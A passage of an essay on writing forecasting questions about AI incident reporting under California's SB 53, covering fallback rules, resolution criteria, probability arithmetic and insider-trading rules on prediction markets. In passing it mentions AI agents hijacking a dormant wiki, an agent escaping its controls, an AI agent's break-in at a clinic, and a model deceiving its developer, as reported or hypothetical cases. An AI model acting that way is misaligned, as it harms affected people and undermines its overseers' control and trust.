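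Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* shows how a fallback rule can go wrong, though it mentions Cal OES only as background. The question resolves No if California repeals SB 53 or the law is "materially altered" before a federal law overrides it. If legislators adopted the wider incident reporting that the state proposed in November, and Congress then overrode the amended law, the question could resolve No even though federal legislation had pre-empted SB 53. The description also gave the wrong deadline, the end of 2026, and at least one trader relied on it. The question's creator blamed AI-generated text and offered to refund any loss.

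Confidential reports would add little to resolving questions about very large harms. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and its forecast was 75% in an early 2025 version of the page. Journalists would almost certainly notice such an event, although its cause might be disputed. Incident summaries are more useful for questions about smaller events that might otherwise stay private.

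### A filing question

A question about Cal OES's first summary could read:

> Will Cal OES file its first summary of critical safety incidents by 31 March 2027?
>
> - This resolves Yes if, by the end of that day in California, Cal OES has filed the report required by section 22757.13(g) of the Business and Professions Code with the Legislative Counsel, or posted it on a state website.
> - The sources, in order of priority, are the file date in the Legislative Counsel's register of agency reports, the Assembly's record of reports received, and a dated copy or announcement on Cal OES's website.
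> - The report counts whatever it contains, even if it covers no incidents or gives no numbers.
> - Resolvers check the sources on 15 May 2027. If none shows that the report was filed or posted by 31 March, the question resolves No.
> - The question also resolves No if the Legislature ends the reporting requirement before Cal OES files.
> - Forecasting closes on 31 March 2027, or when the report becomes public if that is sooner.

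The criteria set one deadline for the filing and a later one for evidence of it. Without the second date, the question could resolve No even if the report was filed on 30 March, because an official hadn't yet updated the register. The criteria cite the section number because Cal OES files other reports, including one on cyberattacks against schools.

A writer could also ask the same question for 1 January and 31 December 2027. Together, the three forecasts would show how late people expect the report to be.

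The same approach works less well in Europe, where the authority doesn't have to publish a report. A writer could ask instead whether the Commission will confirm receiving an incident report, which it has done at least once. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on its agents' takeover of a dormant site, but he wouldn't give the date. Nobody had explained which legal duty the report was filed under. "Will the Commission confirm receiving an incident report from OpenAI?" would therefore have resolved Yes, while a version that required a report "under Article 55" would have been open to dispute.

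### A content question

A numerical question would have no answer if the summary gave no number. A multiple-choice question can include that possibility as one of its answers:

> What total will Cal OES's first summary give for the critical safety incidents it has reviewed? The options are zero, 1 to 4, 5 to 9, 10 or more, and "no usable total". The source is the full report, not its one-page summary or press coverage, and corrections count only if Cal OES posts them within 14 days of the report. The total is of incidents, not reports, and includes incidents reported by developers and by the public. If the report gives the two separately, resolvers add them and subtract any stated overlap. If it mentions an overlap without giving its size, the answer is "no usable total" unless every possible total fits one option. A range counts if it fits within one option. "Several", "a small number" and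 hidden figures count as "no usable total" unless the rest of the report settles the number. "Zero" requires a statement that Cal OES reviewed or received no incidents, so "No incidents to report" isn't enough. The question follows whatever definition of a critical safety incident Cal OES applies. Forecasting closes on 31 December 2026, or when the report becomes public if that is sooner. If Cal OES hasn't published the report by 31 December 2027, the question is annulled.

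If the report listed four incidents from developers and three from the public, and showed that two appeared in both groups, the total would be 4 + 3 − 2 = 5. If it gave only "fewer than five", the answer would be "no usable total", because the total could be anything from zero to four.

The 14-day rule on corrections lets Cal OES fix an arithmetic mistake in a published figure, in either direction, without leaving the question open for years. Polymarket treated upward and downward revisions differently in a question on ChatGPT outages, which Struct's *ChatGPT outage by February 28 2026* reproduces. The question used the first severity rating that OpenAI gave an incident after marking it resolved. Later downgrades didn't count, but an upgrade to an outage did if OpenAI published it in time. That makes Yes slightly more likely than a rule that treats both kinds of revision alike.

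A change in the definition is a small risk for this question, because the first summary should cover only 2026, but the risk is greater for later summaries. A writer who wants comparable figures could add a clause that annuls the question if an amendment to the definition takes effect before the summary's cut-off. The clause should name the section of the law and avoid vague phrases like "materially altered".

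### An event question

> Will loss of control of an AI model kill or injure someone in 2027? "Loss of control" means that a model of any size acts against the instructions of both its developer and its user. Wrong answers, mechanical faults and harm that a person deliberately used the model to cause don't count. Any bodily injury counts, anywhere in the world. The question resolves Yes if public evidence available by 31 March 2029 shows that such an event probably happened in 2027, and No otherwise. Three judges, named before forecasting opens, decide by majority. The evidence can be a state incident summary, a statement by the developer, a court or agency finding, or news reports based on documents or named witnesses. A state summary is enough on its own if it lists a loss-of-control incident in 2027 under a definition that requires death or injury. A summary that shows zero, or that never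 appears, doesn't count as evidence for No. Forecasting closes on 31 December 2027.

The long wait for evidence is needed because an incident in December 2027 might not appear until the summary due on 1 January 2029. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which requires more than $100 million in damage and accepts regulatory filings as a source, allows much less time. The incident must happen in 2026 and be publicly documented by the end of that year, so one in early December could easily miss the deadline. One trader asked whether incidents before the market opened count, and was told that any incident in 2026 does. The criteria should have included this from the start.

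The question includes the clause about a definition that requires injury because California's legislators may drop that requirement. The same heading could then cover an agent that escaped its controls and hurt nobody, and a judge who didn't notice the change could wrongly resolve the question Yes.

This is how the three drafts deal with the most likely problems:

| Problem | Filing question | Content question | Event question |
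|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | No, if Cal OES files after 31 March 2027 | Stays open until 31 December 2027, then annulled | Judges can use other sources, and the summary until 31 March 2029 |
| Prose without a count | Yes, if filed in time | "No usable total" | Yes, if the text describes a qualifying event in 2027 |
| Suppressed figure | Yes, if filed in time | "No usable total", unless other figures give the answer | Judges need another source |
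| Changed definition | No effect | Follows the definition that Cal OES applies | The question's own definition still applies |
| Total that mixes public and developer reports | No effect | Counts the combined total | One qualifying incident is enough, whoever reported it |

The filing question is the most reliable of the three but the least informative about AI. The event question is the most informative but depends on three people's judgement.

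### What a question that defaults to No measures

Suppose a question reads "Will Cal OES's summary describe a model deceiving its developer in 2027?" and resolves No unless the summary's text clearly shows it by the closing date. Five things have to happen for the question to resolve Yes. The numbers below are illustrative guesses at the chance of each step, given that all the earlier ones have happened.

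| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| A model deceives its developer in a way that meets the definition | 60% |
| The developer reports it | 50% |
| Cal OES reviews the report in time | 80% |
| Cal OES publishes the summary before the question closes | 70% |
| A reader can recognize the incident in the text | 60% |

The chance of a Yes is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 10%. A forecaster who thought carefully about AI models and answered 60% would usually score worse than one who knew nothing about them but gave a low probability because they expected problems with the paperwork.

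The answer depends at least as much on reporting as on whether the deception happened. If the deception were certain to happen, the chance of a Yes would rise only to about 17%. If the probability of deception stayed at 60% but the developer's chance of reporting it rose from 50% to 90%, the chance of a Yes would be about 18%. A No would lower the probability that the deception happened only from 60% to about 56%.

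Better wording helps somewhat. Keeping the question open longer might raise the chance that the summary is published in time from 70% to 95%. Accepting any incident that the summary lists under deception, without requiring a date or description, might raise the chance of recognition from 60% to 90%. With both changes, the chance of a Yes would be about 21%, still about a third of the chance that the event happens.

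The calculation goes wrong if a forecaster ignores how the steps are related. For example, suppose half of such incidents are conspicuous, with an 80% chance of being reported, 95% of being reviewed in time and 90% of being recognizable. The other half are obscure, with chances of 20%, 65% and 30%. The averages are still 50%, 80% and 60%, and multiplying them gives 24%. But about 68% of conspicuous incidents and 4% of obscure ones would pass all three steps, which averages 36%. Using 36% instead of 24% raises the chance of a Yes from 10% to about 15%.

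Dependence can also lower the chance of a Yes. If a serious incident made officials slower to approve the summary, the chance of publication before the question closes might fall from 70% to 50%, and the chance of a Yes would be about 7%.

### Default to No, annulment or a panel

Forecasters with the same beliefs about incidents should give different answers under different fallback rules. Suppose the question is "Will Cal OES report at least five incidents?" and there is a 50% chance that it has reviewed that many. Suppose also that Cal OES will print the number 90% of the time if it is five or more, but only 30% of the time if it is smaller, because small counts make companies easier to identify.

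If the question defaults to No when no number is published, the right forecast is 45%. If it is annulled instead, forecasters are scored only when a number is published. There is a 45% chance that a number is published and there were five or more incidents, and a 15% chance that one is published and there were fewer, so the right forecast is 45/60, or 75%. If a panel that knew the true number resolved the question, the right forecast would be 50%. Quoting one of these forecasts as "the chance of five incidents" without mentioning the fallback rule could be badly misleading.

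Defaulting to No always produces an answer and takes little effort. It suits public acts such as passing a law, because people would know if Congress had passed one. Orrery reproduces a Polymarket question on AI legislation that resolves No unless official federal sources, or a consensus of credible reporting, show that the law meets the question's criteria.

The rule is much less suitable for hidden events because it rewards forecasters for doubting that events will be disclosed. Strict wording makes this worse. On Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, a trader objected to a requirement that the AI system cause the harm "directly and unambiguously". The trader predicted that nothing would ever resolve Yes and that this would "say more about the resolver than the question".

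Annulling a question avoids punishing forecasters for a regulator's silence, but it throws away their work and skews the record. If a tournament had 20 questions about AI incidents and annulled the 12 with poor public evidence, the scores would measure only how well people predict incidents that are easy to see. Annulment also gives forecasters who expect to lose a reason to argue that the evidence is unclear.

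Resolving to 50% instead would favor some traders over others. In Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, the creator plans to resolve Yes or No if possible and considers 50% a fallback. At 50%, a trader who bought Yes at 10% would make a large profit, and one who bought Yes at 90% would lose heavily, although nobody had learned which of them was right.

That market also depends on one person's judgement. The creator would count a bomb attack if ChatGPT had invented a new type of bomb that caused a much bigger explosion, but not if it had only repeated instructions available in a manual. The distinction is reasonable, but another judge could easily draw the line elsewhere. Under the criteria described in the LessWrong post *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, the creator also decides whether the AI is "sufficiently advanced".

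If a panel resolves such questions, the result depends less on one person's judgement. Many of the questions in *Long list of AI questions* refer to a "resolution council", a group that would make a subjective judgement where no public source gives a clear answer. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority would be right about 90% of the time. In practice their mistakes won't be independent, because all three would read the same vague summary.

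Panels also take time, since each judge may have to read court filings and news reports for every question, and forecasters may end up predicting the judges' opinions. Judges can't see confidential reports, so they can't discover an incident that nobody has made public. The event question above still resolves No for such an incident, but its judges can use any evidence that has emerged elsewhere.

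Defaulting to No is the best rule for the filing question, because Cal OES has to post the report. For the content question, a "no usable total" option is the best choice, and annulment is reasonable only if no report appears. The event question needs a panel whose members publish their reasons.

### People who already know the answer

Some people will know the answer to a content question before it closes, including the developer's employees and lawyers who prepared a report, the Cal OES staff who reviewed it, and any legislators or officials the office shared it with. An official drafting the summary can also decide the answer. For example, an official who had bet on "no usable total" could win by writing "a small number of incidents".

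In the US, the main rule against this is Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. It bans trading on important non-public information if the trader breaches an existing duty or got the information by fraud or deception. *Trading On Integrity* (2026), by the law firm Katten, warns that it is unsettled whether the rule covers traders who can influence an outcome, or who have advance knowledge but no traditional duty of confidentiality.

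A developer's employee who bet on the company's own secret report would probably break the rule. It is less clear whether a clinic manager would break it by reporting an AI agent's break-in to Cal OES and then betting that the count would be above zero, because the manager may have no duty to keep the report secret.

Some exchanges have stricter rules, which according to Katten can cover people affiliated with the agency whose data decides the contract, people with early access to the information, and anyone able to influence the outcome, with no need to prove a breach of duty. On 23 March 2026, Polymarket changed its rules to ban trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and trading by people who can influence the outcome. The changes cover both its offshore market and its smaller US exchange, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny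 Grows* (2026). The ban on trading in breach of a duty applies even to information obtained secondhand, according to Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026).

Under Polymarket's rules, the official drafting the summary clearly couldn't bet on it, and the clinic manager probably couldn't either, since filing a report can raise the count. Kalshi's changes that day were narrower. AP's *Kalshi and Polymarket rush to ban insider trading* described them as a ban on political candidates trading on their own campaigns and a block on people in college or professional sports trading on their own sports. Kalshi may have other rules that cover a state official, so a trader would need to check the contract's terms.

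In February, the CFTC issued an advisory on misconduct in prediction markets after Kalshi took action against two sets of traders, according to Latham & Watkins' *Why Prediction Market Regulation Is At Major Inflection Point*. Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets* reports that the agency expects exchanges to act as the "first line of defense".

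The Block's *Kalshi's Quintenz says insider trading is 'just easier to see'* (2026) reports that Brian Quintenz, a former CFTC commissioner who sits on Kalshi's board, argued that insider trading is easier to see in prediction markets than in stocks. That may be true when a politician bets on a word and then says it. But an expert quoted by S&P Global (2026) said that platforms can't identify insider trading unless the pattern is obviously suspicious, such as a perfect betting record. The expert's view seems more relevant here, because one bet a year on a state report would leave no pattern.

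At the same event as Quintenz, another former commissioner, Dan Berkovitz, called for limits on trading by employees of organizations involved in a contract. Companies can also set their own limits. OpenAI fired an employee in February for trading on confidential information in prediction markets, and its policy now explicitly bans this, S&P Global reported, citing Wired. In March, Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reported that few of the more than 100 companies, law firms and other businesses Semafor contacted had such rules.

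Letting insiders trade would make the forecast more accurate, but it would also weaken the confidentiality of the reports. If the price of "at least one incident" jumped from 20% to 90% in a week without any news, readers would guess that someone had seen a report, and might be able to work out which company had filed it. Developers would then have less reason to be candid with the state.

Question writers can reduce the problem by closing a question before the events it covers. If a question about incidents in 2027 closes on 31 December 2026, nobody can know how many there will be, although officials could still influence what the summary contains. However, forecasters then can't respond to anything they learn during 2027. On platforms that don't use money, writers can also ask people with access to incident reports not to take part.

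Regulators could instead ask insiders for forecasts openly. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, the European Commission is considering requiring AI providers to estimate when their future models will exceed the highest tier of systemic risk reached by their existing models. The Commission may also use combined forecasts from across the industry. These plans cover model capabilities, not incidents, but a regulator could collect predictions of reportable incidents in the same way and compare them with the reports it later received.
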